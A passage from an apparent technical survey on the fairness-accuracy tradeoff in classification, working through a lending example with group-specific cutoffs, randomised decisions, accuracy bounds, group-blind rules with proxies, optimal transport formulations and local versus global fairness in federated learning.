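The multiplier λ is also the slope of the frontier, so close to exact demographic parity, closing another percentage point of the gap adds 0.32 mistakes per 100 applicants. The applicants the model approves in group 1 have a soft label of 0.8, just above that group's cutoff. At λ = 0.36 the cutoff would reach 0.8 and the lender would start refusing them. This is why a small change in the weight on each kind of mistake was enough to change the optimal plan.

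Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, point out that the cutoffs move in opposite directions, by amounts that depend on group size. Under demographic parity, group 0's cutoff falls by 40 points and group 1's rises by 27, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the groups. Changing one decision affects a small group's selection rate more than a large group's, so it is worth accepting a less accurate decision in the small group.

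### When the lender must decide at random

The cutoffs don't specify the decision for people whose soft label is exactly at the cutoff. Without a fairness rule, either decision has the same expected error, because someone with a soft label of 1/2 is equally likely to repay or default. Under a fairness rule, the choice matters because it determines whether the gap equals the permitted size.

The demographic parity cutoff of 0.097 in the table is the soft label of all 24.8 applicants in group 0 whom the model refuses. Group 0's selection rate would be 100% if the lender approved all of them and 38% if it refused them all. The lender needs 50%, so it approves about one in five of them at random. Under equal opportunity, the people at the cutoff are the 30 applicants the model approves in group 1, and the lender refuses one in eight of them.

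*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves that randomising at the cutoff is sometimes necessary for the best accuracy. If this lender had to make the same decision for everyone with the same features, its possible selection rates would be 0, 38%, 62% and 100% in group 0, and 0, 50% and 100% in group 1. It could then satisfy demographic parity exactly only by refusing everyone or approving everyone. Its error would be at least 38%, compared with 27.9% when it may randomise.

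*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) describes the optimal rule with randomisation built in. The lender sorts a group's feature combinations from highest to lowest soft label and approves applicants in that order until it reaches a fixed fraction of the group. If only some of the people with a given combination fit within that fraction, the lender picks them at random. Demographic parity uses the same fraction in both groups, here 50%. For equal false positive rates, the paper defines one such rule for each common rate r and finds the best r by convex optimisation. Here the best r is 20%. The resulting rule follows the model in group 1 and approves two thirds of the model's "yes" applicants in group 0, with an error of 22.7%.

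Randomness is unnecessary under these single-gap rules if soft labels vary so finely that almost nobody sits exactly on a cutoff. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* assumes such fine variation. *Fairness vs Performance* states that the optimal cutoffs are deterministic for any population, but the four-combination example is a counterexample. A lender will have few applicants tied at a cutoff if its features are detailed, but may have many if they are coarse.

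Equalized odds is different because it limits two gaps, and so needs two Lagrange multipliers. In the example, the multipliers that produce the solution give approval and refusal the same penalised loss for every applicant in group 1, whatever their soft label, so the cutoff rule doesn't determine whom to approve in that group. The solution reverses one in six of the model's outputs, refusing some people with a soft label of 0.8 while approving some with 0.2, which no single cutoff can do. Finer soft labels wouldn't necessarily help, because the group that is easier to predict may need a worse pair of rates than any cutoff would give it.

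### The distribution of soft labels is enough

*Fairness vs Performance* shows that the features affect the frontier only through the distribution of soft labels in each group. For the lender in the example, 38% of people in group 0 have a soft label of 0.368 and the rest have 0.097, while in group 1 half have 0.8 and half have 0.2. Another lender with different features but the same two distributions would have the same frontier.

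This is because accuracy and the fairness gap are averages. Suppose 100 people in a group have a soft label of 0.3 and a classifier approves 40 of them. On average, 12 of those 40 will repay, whichever 40 it chose and whatever features it used. We can therefore calculate the classifier's selection rate, true positive rate and accuracy from the share of people it approves at each soft label. We can calculate the false positive rate the same way, so the conclusion also holds for equalized odds, even though the paper's theorem about cutoffs covers only one fairness gap at a time.

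This makes the frontier easier to locate than the classifiers that lie on it. One can find the frontier by trying pairs of cutoffs on a fine grid, calculating each pair's accuracy and unfairness from the two distributions, and keeping the pairs that no other pair beats. The paper's main example used a thousand cutoffs per group. A regulator who only wants to know whether a fairer classifier could exist needs just the distributions. A lender who wants to run a classifier that reaches the frontier still has to estimate each applicant's soft label. Estimating the distributions from data raises separate problems.

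The grid in the paper includes rules that approve people below a cutoff instead of above it. Demographic parity and equal opportunity never require such rules, but other fairness definitions can. In one example, a medical treatment helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't, and fairness means that both groups benefit equally on average. Over most of the frontier, the best rule treated the people in one group who were least likely to have the disease, which lowered that group's average benefit to match the other's.

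Predictive parity raises the same problem for the lender. In group 0, at most 37% of approved applicants can repay. In group 1, if the lender approves people from the highest soft label down, at least 50% of those approved can repay. A lender that approves applicants from both groups can equalise the two percentages only by favouring applicants in group 1 who are less likely to repay. *Fairness vs Performance* treats such rules as a reason to examine how an optimal classifier makes its decisions, as well as its position on the curve.

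### A bound from five numbers

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, give a cruder limit that doesn't require the whole distribution. For each group a, let Dₐ be the largest difference between true and false positive rates that any classifier using the features can achieve there. This is the total variation distance between the features of the group's positives and those of its negatives. It is 0 if the features don't separate them at all and 1 if they separate them perfectly. Let p be the base rate of the whole population, w₀ and w₁ the groups' shares, and ε the permitted gap in each rate. Then

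accuracy ≤ max(p, 1 − p) + min(T₀, T₁)

T₀ = min(p, 1 − p) D₀ + w₁ε

T₁ = min(p, 1 − p) D₁ + w₀ε

The proof for exact equalized odds takes two steps. Both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, so for the 100 applicants

accuracy = 0.62 + 0.38t − 0.62f = 0.62 + 0.38(t − f) − 0.24f

Dropping the last term can only raise the total, and t − f can't exceed the smaller of D₀ and D₁. With the four feature combinations, D₀ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and D₁ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so accuracy is at most 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.4 = 77.2%. Under equalized odds, the group that is harder to predict therefore limits accuracy for both groups. If we permit a gap of ε, the other group's true positive rate can be up to ε higher and its false positive rate up to ε lower, which adds at most ε times that group's share to the accuracy.

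The true maximum is 70%. The bound is 7.2 points higher because it drops a term equal to 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072, where 0.30 is the optimal false positive rate. That term is zero when half the population has a positive label and grows as the labels become less balanced. The bound also rises quickly with the permitted gap. At a gap of 10 points it is 83.2%, although the lender can't exceed 80% even with no fairness rule. For these features, the bound is tighter than the limit set by the Bayes error only when the permitted gap is below about 5 points.

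Zhong and Tandon also derive an upper bound without a fairness rule, using the distance between all positives and all negatives. They estimated both bounds for Adult, for defendants scored by COMPAS, and for a dataset about law school admissions:

| Dataset | Distances within the two groups | Bound, no fairness rule | Bound, gap of 5 points | Bound, exact equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.31 and 0.34 | 80.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
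| Law School | 0.44 and 0.42 | 81.4% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| Adult | 0.55 and 0.60 | 91.4% | 90.9% | 89.0% |

The upper bound on accuracy for COMPAS falls from 80.1% to 69.5% under equalized odds, but the actual loss of accuracy may not be 10.6 points, because the distance from each bound to the true maximum can differ. For the lender in the example, the bounds are 82.3% and 77.2%, a difference of 5.1 points, while the actual loss is 10 points.

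The figures also depend on distances that Zhong and Tandon estimated by training neural networks to tell positives from negatives. Apart from sampling error, the separation a network achieves can't exceed the true distance. If the networks missed some of the available information, the estimated distances and the bounds are both too low, and a better classifier could exceed those bounds.

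## How much does it matter whether the classifier may use group membership?

With some exceptions, American lenders may not ask for or consider an applicant's race (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024, *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*). If the groups were racial, most of the rules in the last two sections would be illegal for these lenders, because they treat applicants with the same features differently depending on their group. Rules that may do this are called group-aware, and all others group-blind. A group-aware rule can always ignore the group, so the best group-aware rule is at least as accurate as the best group-blind one at every level of fairness. The difference in accuracy depends on the fairness definition and on how much the other features reveal about the group.

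### The worked model without the group

Take the yes-or-no model that the lender post-processed earlier, and hide the group. The lender now has one pair of approval probabilities, u after a yes and v after a no, instead of a pair for each group. Adding the two groups together gives these counts:

| Model's output | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 29.6 | 15.6 |
| No | 8.4 | 46.4 |

The number of mistakes is therefore

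38 − 14u + 38v

Without a fairness rule, the lender follows the model (u = 1, v = 0) and makes 24 mistakes. The group-aware lender made 20, because it could refuse everyone in group 0.

Demographic parity requires

0.38u + 0.62v = 0.5u + 0.5v, or 0.12(u − v) = 0

and equal true positive rates require

0.7u + 0.3v = 0.8u + 0.2v, or 0.1(u − v) = 0

Equal false positive rates lead to u = v in the same way. Any one of these conditions forces the lender to ignore the model's output and approve everyone at the same rate. The lender then makes 38 + 24u mistakes, and makes the fewest by refusing everyone.

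| Requirement | Least error, group-aware | Least error, group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% |
| Equal opportunity | 26.3% | 38% |
| Demographic parity | 27.9% | 38% |
| Equalized odds | 30% | 38% |

The two frontiers for demographic parity meet at a gap of 12 points, where both lenders follow the model. Below that, each further one-point reduction in the gap adds 0.32 mistakes per 100 applicants if the lender may use the group and 1.17 if it may not. At a gap of 6 points, the error rate is 25.9% for the lender that may use the group and 31% for the one that may not.

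Hiding the group still helps group 0 if the lender faces no fairness rule. The group-aware lender approves nobody in group 0, whereas the group-blind lender approves 5.6 of the group's 8 repayers, and the selection-rate gap falls from 50 percentage points to 12. So a ban on using the group can narrow the gap when there is no fairness rule, but when there is one, the ban makes the lender give up much more to meet it.

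### Moving scores to a common distribution

Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, gives a compact description of the accuracy that group-aware rules lose under demographic parity. Suppose the lender gives each applicant a score and wants the scores to have the same distribution in both groups. Each group's original score distribution is a fixed marginal. The lender chooses a common distribution for the new scores and a plan for moving people from old scores to new ones. This plan, called a coupling, is a joint distribution of old and new scores, so the lender is again searching over joint distributions with fixed marginals.

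If the lender measures error by the average squared difference between score and label, moving a score from x to y costs (x − y)². The least average cost of turning one distribution into another is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂². Let νₐ be the distribution of soft labels in group a and wₐ the group's share of the population. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that

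least added squared error = min over ν of Σ wₐ W₂²(νₐ, ν)

The best ν is the barycentre of the groups' distributions, a kind of weighted average. In the same year, Le Gouic and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem that also covers predictions made up of several numbers.

The theorem also gives each person's new score:

new score = Σ_b w_b Q_b(Fₐ(old score))

Fₐ converts a score into a rank within the person's own group, and Q_b looks up the score at that rank in group b. Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. To set a candidate's fair salary, an employer finds the person with the same rank in the other group and pays both the same weighted average of their market salaries. The formula assumes scores vary continuously, so ranks have no ties.

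For example, let soft labels be uniform between 0 and 0.4 in group 0 and between 0.3 and 0.7 in group 1, which fits the base rates of 20% and 50%. People with the same rank always have scores 0.3 apart. An applicant in group 0 with a score of 0.1 is a quarter of the way up the group, and the counterpart in group 1 has 0.4. Both get 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. Everyone in group 0 moves up by 0.18 and everyone in group 1 moves down by 0.12, so the new scores are uniform between 0.18 and 0.58 in both groups. The cost is

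0.4 × 0.18² + 0.6 × 0.12² = 0.0216

which raises the squared error from about 0.201 to 0.222. Moving group 0 all the way up to group 1's distribution would cost 0.036.

Closing only half the gap moves everyone half as far, and since the loss is squared, it falls to a quarter, or 0.0054. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that this even compromise is only one way to relax demographic parity. It results from penalising the squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' new scores. A penalty on total variation, which counts how many people would need a different score for the distributions to match, instead moves some people all the way to their full-parity scores and leaves the others' scores unchanged.

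Yes-or-no decisions fit the same framework, except that the new scores can only be 0 or 1. Moving a soft label η to 1 costs 1 − η and moving it to 0 costs η, which are the chances of a mistake. Xian and colleagues proved that the least error under demographic parity is

min over q of Σ wₐ · ½W₁(rₐ, q)

Here rₐ is the distribution of label probabilities in group a, q is a common distribution of decisions, and W₁ is the transport cost with distance as the cost of a move. The factor of ½ appears because the distance sums the changes in both labels' probabilities. This formula gives the total error, whereas the formula for squared error gives only the increase. For approximate parity, each group has its own q, and the program limits how far these may differ.

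In the example, let the lender approve the fraction s with the highest scores in each group. The total error works out to

0.38 − 0.16s + 0.4s²

which is lowest at s = 0.2, where it equals 36.4%. Without the fairness rule the lender would refuse everyone in group 0 and half of group 1, with an error of 32%.

The fair scores lead to the same decisions. The new scores run from 0.18 to 0.58, so only the top 20% of each group score above 0.5. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, cite a 2023 proof that, when the rule may use the group, applying a single cutoff to the best fair score always gives the best fair classifier. This also holds if approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would repay have different costs, provided the lender adjusts the cutoff to match.

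### Proxies for a hidden group

A group-blind lender can't look up ranks within a group, but it may know something that correlates with the group. Let π(x) be the probability that someone with features x belongs to group 1. Approving an extra 1% of the population, all with features x, raises group 1's selection rate by π(x)/w₁ points and group 0's by (1 − π(x))/w₀. It therefore changes the gap by

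Δ(x) = π(x)/w₁ − (1 − π(x))/w₀

points. If the lender pays a charge of λ per unit of gap, as in the earlier derivation of cutoffs, the best rule is to approve when

η(x) > 1/2 + λΔ(x)/2

When the features include the group, π(x) is 0 or 1 and this formula gives the two group-specific cutoffs. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) likewise treats the group-aware problem as a special case of the group-blind one. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such cutoffs to several sensitive characteristics at once, as well as to equal opportunity and other definitions of fairness.

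To see what this does to applicants, suppose the blind lender also knows which of two districts each person lives in. The north contains 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Within each group, the district is unrelated to repayment and to the model's output. The best rule under exact demographic parity is then:

| District and model's output | Applicants | Soft label | Share in group 1 | Decision |
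|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, yes | 18.2 | 0.51 | 33% | Approve all |
| North, no | 25.8 | 0.12 | 23% | Refuse all |
| South, yes | 27.0 | 0.75 | 89% | Approve 63% |
| South, no | 29.0 | 0.18 | 83% | Refuse all |

The lender that knows the district but not the group has an error of 29%, compared with 38% for the lender that knows neither and 27.9% for the one that knows the group. Knowing the district recovers most of the accuracy lost to the ban, but only because the district is a rough substitute for the group. The ban makes fairness require a large loss of accuracy when the other features reveal little about the group, but does little to stop the lender from using the group when they reveal a lot. Generali Lince and colleagues describe noisy information about the group as interpolating between the blind and aware problems.

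The substitute also harms some applicants, including members of group 0, whom the rule is supposed to help. The lender approves every northern applicant with a soft label of 0.51 but refuses more than a third of southern applicants with a soft label of 0.75. Group 0 applicants with a yes are equally likely to repay in either district, but those in the south lose 37% of their loans because most of their neighbours belong to group 1.

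Divol and Gaucher proved that this is a general feature of blind rules for scores. The best fair blind score depends only on η(x) and Δ(x), so it relies on an estimate of the hidden group. It can also change the order of people's original scores within a group, which the group-aware formula never does. Divol and Gaucher call this disparate treatment by indirect means, and warn that it can make decisions depend on facts unrelated to the outcome.

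In transport terms, each person now starts from a pair of numbers, η and Δ, and the cost of moving a score from η to y is (η − y)²/|Δ|. This cost is lower for people whose features are more informative about their group, because changing their scores does more to align the groups. The problem has no general closed-form solution, but one can solve it numerically.

The single-cutoff shortcut can also fail. It works for blind rules if and only if the best fair classifiers are nested, meaning that the lender never approves an applicant under a strict standard whom it would refuse under a laxer one. Divol and Gaucher constructed cases that violate this condition. The way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy changes with the standard, so the lender may start to favour different people.

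A simpler approach is to guess each person's group and apply the group-aware rule to the guess. Generali Lince and colleagues found that this generally fails to achieve demographic parity. In the example, the lender would treat northerners as group 0 and southerners as group 1. It would approve everyone with a yes and 6 in 31 northerners with a no, but the two groups' selection rates would still differ by 4.3 points. Some of the extra approvals meant for group 0 would go to members of group 1 in the north, and members of group 0 in the south would get none.

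### Real datasets with the group hidden

Lazri and colleagues measured how much worse a classifier does when it cannot use group membership, using the Adult, law school and Dutch census datasets. They divided the possible feature values into 256 cells and solved the feature-constrained program with the cell as the only feature. Each cell's score is the chance that someone in it is approved, and the program is linear in these scores for every group fairness definition they used. They also added a form of individual fairness, which limits how much the scores of neighbouring cells may differ.

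They estimated that the real data were enough for only 48 cells on Adult, 20 on the law school data and 59 on the Dutch census. They therefore trained a generative model on each dataset and drew a million artificial people from it to fill the 256 cells. At the coarser resolutions, the artificial and real distributions matched well, with correlations of at least 0.88. That check doesn't cover the finer cells, and a million samples can't correct mistakes in the generative model.

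They compared four scenarios, which differed in whether the classifier could see the group and whether its features had to be decorrelated, that is, to have the same distribution in both groups. The decorrelation requirement reflects practice at some banks, where a compliance team sees sensitive information and a separate team builds models from data that should not reveal it.

When the classifier could use group membership, it could usually satisfy one fairness definition exactly with little loss of accuracy. Satisfying two definitions at once was harder, and which pairs conflicted depended on the dataset. The difficult pairs included equal accuracy in both groups on the Adult and law school data, and demographic parity on the Dutch data.

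Hiding group membership from the classifier lowered the frontiers on all three datasets. When accuracy and false positive rates had to be exactly equal across groups, the additional loss of accuracy was about 3% on Adult and about 10% on the law school data. These figures apply to classifiers whose only input is the cell. Real models use more detailed inputs, some of which may reveal the group, so the figures may overstate the loss from hiding it.

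Lazri and colleagues also found that cells almost certain of approval could lie next to cells almost certain of refusal when they required exactly equal accuracy across groups and set no individual-fairness constraint. Linear programming helps explain this, because an optimal solution lies at a corner of the permitted set. With one or two group constraints, all but one or two cells then have scores of exactly 0 or 1. The solution closes the gap between groups with the smallest loss of accuracy, regardless of whether neighbouring cells contain similar people.

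Limiting the differences between neighbours smoothed the scores, but combining this limit with even one definition of group fairness could reduce accuracy considerably, especially when group membership was hidden from the classifier. The result also depends on the measure of similarity between people, which Lazri and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

Decorrelating the features from group membership typically reduced accuracy by about 2% or less. A second convex program moved people between cells at random to make the groups' distributions match, while keeping the original classifier's fairness. The distributions matched almost completely for most combinations of definitions. Accuracy fell much more in two cases, by 6.1% on the Dutch data and 5.6% on the law school data, both with equal accuracy and individual fairness required and the group visible to the classifier.

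These losses add to whatever the fair classifier had already lost. Any rule that uses fully decorrelated features satisfies demographic parity, so decorrelation should add little loss when the classifier already satisfies it. In principle, the compliance team could replace all the features with the fair decision itself, which then has the same distribution in both groups. Decorrelation was least complete for the pair of equal accuracy and equalized odds, which doesn't include demographic parity. On the Dutch data with the group hidden, the program removed only about two thirds of the difference between the groups' features.

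### When a regulator should exclude an input

The comparisons so far assume that whoever cares about fairness also chooses the classifier. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies a regulator who can control only the inputs. The regulator may withhold an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. A lender who cares only about accuracy then builds the best classifier it can from what remains.

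Each classifier has two error rates, one for each group. Accuracy improves when both rates fall, and fairness improves when the difference between them shrinks. The frontier consists of the achievable pairs of error rates that no other achievable pair beats on these measures. Its shape depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other group under the classifier that is best for it, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best classifiers.

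A policy that raises both groups' errors is never on the frontier when inputs are group-balanced, however much the regulator cares about fairness. When inputs are group-skewed, part of the frontier may consist of such policies, and there the regulator can shrink the gap further only by making predictions worse for both groups.

If the classifier can see the group, the lender can minimise each group's error separately. The frontier starts at that point. Along it, the better-served group's error rises until the two groups' errors are equal, while the other group's error stays at its minimum. On this measure of fairness, a group-aware lender can close the gap only by levelling down in this way.

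Liang and colleagues proved that hiding the group makes every regulator worse off when the remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced, whatever weight the regulator puts on fairness. The worked model meets this condition:

| Rule | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best blind rule for group 0 (refuse everyone) | 20% | 50% |
| Best blind rule for group 1 (follow the model) | 30% | 20% |
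| Most accurate group-aware rule | 20% | 20% |

The group-aware rule beats both blind rules, and any mixture of them, on accuracy and on fairness. However, it approves nobody in group 0, and judged by selection rates it is the least fair of the three, with a gap of 50 points compared with 0 and 12 for the blind rules. The theorem uses a single measure of loss for both accuracy and fairness, so it doesn't apply to a regulator who measures accuracy by counting mistakes and fairness by comparing selection rates.

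If the inputs are group-skewed, some regulators gain nothing from letting the classifier use group membership. For example, a regulator who wants to minimise the worse-off group's error gains nothing if a blind classifier can already achieve the lowest possible error for that group.

Excluding other inputs can also make sense when the group is hidden. In Liang and colleagues' example, two groups are the same size and half of each has a positive label. The only useful input is a test that is always right in one group and right 60% of the time in the other. Without the test, both groups have an error rate of 50%. With it, the rates are 0% and 40%, and even partial information about the test result makes them unequal. A regulator who cares only about equality therefore bans the test, although the ban makes predictions worse for both groups.

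If the regulator can use the group, a ban is no longer the best choice. The regulator can pass on the test result unchanged for the second group and reverse it 40% of the time for the first, which gives both groups an error of 40%. The lender does not need to see the group, so its classifier is formally blind, but the whole procedure still treats people with the same test result differently depending on their group. More generally, once the group is available, no regulator should completely exclude an input that changes the best decision for some people in each group. A regulator who cares enough about the gap adds noise only for the better-served group, and one who cares less passes on everything.

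Liang and colleagues apply this to university admissions. After the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, a university that cares enough about fairness may have a new reason to ignore test scores. Their model leaves out limits on places and unequal access to the tests, so it shows a possible motive but is not enough to decide what a university should do.

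They also examined two sets of medical records. In the first, with 48,784 patients, algorithms predicted who would have the greatest health needs. The classifier that was best for Black patients had an error of 4.2% for them and 1.9% for white patients, and the one that was best for white patients had errors of 4.9% and 1.8%. White patients had the lower error either way, so the inputs were group-skewed. In the second, with 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, algorithms predicted who would return to hospital, and the error was about 39% for both women and men, whichever group the classifier was best for. In either dataset, allowing separate algorithms for each group made little difference to a designer who cared only about total error or only about equality, but it helped designers who gave some weight to both.

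## What happens when fairness must hold both within and across institutions?

In federated learning, several institutions, such as banks or hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. Each institution trains the model on its own records, and a central server combines the results into a shared version.

A shared model can approve women and men at the same overall rate but still approve men more often at one bank and women more often at another. It can also approve both groups at the same rate within every bank but approve men at a much higher rate overall, if most men use a bank with a high approval rate and most women use one with a low rate.

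Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, measure both problems with mutual information. Let Z be a person's group (written A in earlier sections), S the institution and Ŷ the prediction:

- global disparity: I(Z; Ŷ)
- local disparity: I(Z; Ŷ | S)

Global disparity is zero exactly when demographic parity holds across all customers taken together. Local disparity is the average of the disparities within each institution, weighted by institution size. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds at every institution.

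### Two banks with different customers

Suppose two banks have 100 customers each, and the label depends only on the bank:

| | Women | Men | Who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 0 | 90 | 10 | Nobody |
| Bank 1 | 10 | 90 | Everybody |

The perfect classifier approves everyone at bank 1 and nobody at bank 0. It treats women and men at the same bank the same way, so it achieves local fairness without losing accuracy. Overall, however, 10% of women and 90% of men get loans, and the global disparity is 0.53 bits.

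If only global parity is required, the formula from the marginals-only program applies. The two groups are the same size and their base rates are 80 points apart, so the lowest possible error is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. For example, approving 80 of the women at bank 0 achieves this error and gives both groups an approval rate of 90%. Bank 0 then approves 89% of women and no men.

Now require both. Local parity means that each bank has a single approval rate, r₀ or r₁, for women and men alike. The overall rates are then

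women: 0.9r₀ + 0.1r₁

men: 0.1r₀ + 0.9r₁

These are equal only if r₀ = r₁. If both rates equal r, the lenders approve 100r defaulters at bank 0 and refuse 100(1 − r) repayers at bank 1. The total is 100 mistakes among 200 people for any r, an error rate of 0.50.

| Permitted global gap | Least error, global rule only | Least error, with exact local parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 points | 0.35 | 0.44 |
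| 40 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 80 points | 0 | 0 |

Below 80 points, adding local parity multiplies the error by 1.25. Bank 0 could otherwise give all its extra loans to women, but local parity requires one in ten to go to a man, which widens the gap again. Ten mistaken loans therefore narrow the gap only as much as eight would without local parity.

Exact fairness both within and across banks imposes one equation on the banks' approval rates. With two banks that have different gender mixes, that equation forces the rates to be equal. A third bank would loosen this requirement. For example, if it served the same share of all women as of all men, it could set any approval rate.

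### The convex program

Hamman and Dutta's general version is the Accuracy and Global-Local Fairness Optimality Problem, or AGLFOP. It adds the institution to the marginals-only program. Its unknowns are the probabilities Q(z, s, y, ŷ) of each combination of group, institution, label and prediction:

minimise the sum of Q(z, s, y, ŷ) over all entries with y ≠ ŷ

subject to Q(z, s, y, ŷ) ≥ 0

and Q(z, s, y, 0) + Q(z, s, y, 1) = P(z, s, y)

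and I(Z; Ŷ) ≤ ε_g and I(Z; Ŷ | S) ≤ ε_l

The institutions can set up the program without sharing any records, because each needs to report only how many of its customers fall into each combination of group and label.

To prove that the program is convex, take two permitted tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let Q = θQ₁ + (1 − θ)Q₂, where 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1.

1. The entries of Q are not negative. For each group, institution and label they add up to θP(z, s, y) + (1 − θ)P(z, s, y) = P(z, s, y), so Q keeps the fixed marginals.
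2. The error is a sum of entries, so the error of Q is exactly the same blend of the two errors.
3. Every table has the same P(z). The prediction rates within a group, Q(ŷ | z) = Σ Q(z, s, y, ŷ)/P(z), therefore have a constant denominator, and the rates in Q are a blend of those in Q₁ and Q₂. So are the overall rates Q(ŷ).
4. Global disparity is the sum over z and ŷ of P(z) Q(ŷ | z) log[Q(ŷ | z)/Q(ŷ)]. The log-sum inequality states that, for positive numbers, (a₁ + a₂) log[(a₁ + a₂)/(b₁ + b₂)] ≤ a₁ log(a₁/b₁) + a₂ log(a₂/b₂). Put a₁ = θQ₁(ŷ | z) and b₁ = θQ₁(ŷ), and define a₂ and b₂ the same way with 1 − θ and Q₂. The factors θ and 1 − θ cancel inside the logarithms on the right. Multiplying by P(z) and summing shows that the global disparity of Q is at most the blend of the two disparities. If Q₁ and Q₂ are both within the cap, so is Q.
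5. The same argument works inside each institution, where the mix of groups is also the same in every table. Averaging over institutions gives the inequality for local disparity.

The third step depends on the fixed marginals. One table might contain only women, all refused, and another only men, all approved. Neither has any disparity, because each contains only one group, but an even blend of them has a disparity of one bit.

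### Bits and percentage points

A cap in bits is hard to interpret, so Hamman and Dutta relate it to the gap in selection rates. If α is one group's share of the population, then

gap ≤ √(I(Z; Ŷ)/2) / (2α(1 − α))

The proof compares the true joint distribution of group and prediction with the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The total variation distance between these distributions is 2α(1 − α) times the gap. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the mutual information. The same bound holds within each institution, with that institution's α.

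Pinsker's inequality uses information in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The perfect classifier for the two banks has a disparity of 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, so its gap can be at most 86 points. The true gap is 80 points. Using bits in the formula also gives a valid limit, but a looser one, which here exceeds 100 points.

Because of the factor α(1 − α), a cap in bits protects small groups only weakly. With two groups of equal size, a cap of 0.01 bits keeps the gap below 12 percentage points. If one group is only 1% of applicants, a lender could refuse all of its members, approve half of everyone else and still have a disparity of just under 0.01 bits. Small institutions have the same problem, because local disparity is an average weighted by size. Hamman and Dutta mention a variant that penalises only the worst institution. For demographic parity, one can also cap the gaps in percentage points,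 as in the table for the two banks, which makes the program linear.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

To show where the two kinds of fairness agree, Hamman and Dutta use the partial information decomposition described earlier, with the institution in place of the label. They call the part unique to the prediction unique disparity, the redundant part redundant disparity and the synergy masked disparity. These add up as follows:

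global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

The paper illustrates each kind with a loan classifier used at two banks:

| Kind | Customers | Classifier | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Half women at both banks | Approves all men and no women | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 90% women at one bank, 90% men at the other | Approves everyone at the second bank and nobody at the first | 0.53 bits | 0 |
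| Masked | Half women at both banks | Approves only men at one bank and only women at the other | 0 | 1 bit |

Suppose that in each case these decisions are also the correct ones. The program then gives the least error under each rule:

| Disparity of the perfect classifier | Local parity only | Global parity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
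| Masked | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The decomposition also determines when one kind of fairness implies the other. If local disparity is zero, the unique and masked parts are zero, so global disparity equals the redundant part. Local fairness therefore implies global fairness exactly when the redundant part is also zero. The redundant part can't exceed I(Z; S), the information that the institution gives about the group, so local fairness guarantees global fairness if every institution serves the same mix of groups. In practice the mix depends on the customers, and the model's designers can't change it.

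The designers can control how many people the model approves at each institution. Equal approval rates across institutions don't remove redundant disparity on their own, but they do if masked disparity is also zero. Local fairness guarantees zero masked disparity, so a model that is fair inside every bank and approves the same share of customers at each is also fair globally. In the two-bank example, meeting both conditions raises the error to 0.50.

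In the other direction, a globally fair model is locally fair exactly when it has no masked disparity. Another theorem in the paper states that local disparity is always below global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. That condition is too strict for any particular model, because global disparity minus local disparity equals redundant disparity minus masked disparity. Local disparity is therefore smaller whenever masked disparity is below redundant disparity, and the paper's experiments include many such models with masked disparity above zero.

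### Experiments on synthetic data and Adult

Hamman and Dutta solved the program for a synthetic dataset divided between two institutions in three ways. When both institutions had the same mix of groups, tightening either cap lowered the best achievable accuracy by a similar amount. When each institution served mostly one group, the global cap caused almost all of the loss. When the label depended on the combination of group and institution, as in the masked example, the local cap caused most of it. With one group making up 90% of each institution, no classifier that was exactly fair at both levels could be more than 64% accurate.

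They also trained neural networks on Adult with FedAvg, the standard federated method, in which the server averages the institutions' models. They then repeated the training with a penalty at each institution for local differences in selection rates. All figures are in bits:

| How they divided Adult | Global | Local | Global, with penalty | Local, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of women and men | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
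| Women concentrated at one institution | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Label depends on sex and institution together | 0.032 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.094 |

For scale, the bound above turns 0.036 bits on Adult into a gap of at most 25 points.

The penalty worked well only when the institutions had the same mix. The second division had almost no local disparity to remove, and both local and global disparity rose. Hamman and Dutta say the penalty also made matters worse in the third division, but there it nearly halved local disparity while global disparity rose by about a third. These results come from one simple penalty at one weight, so they are a reason for caution about local methods but don't show that every such method would fail.

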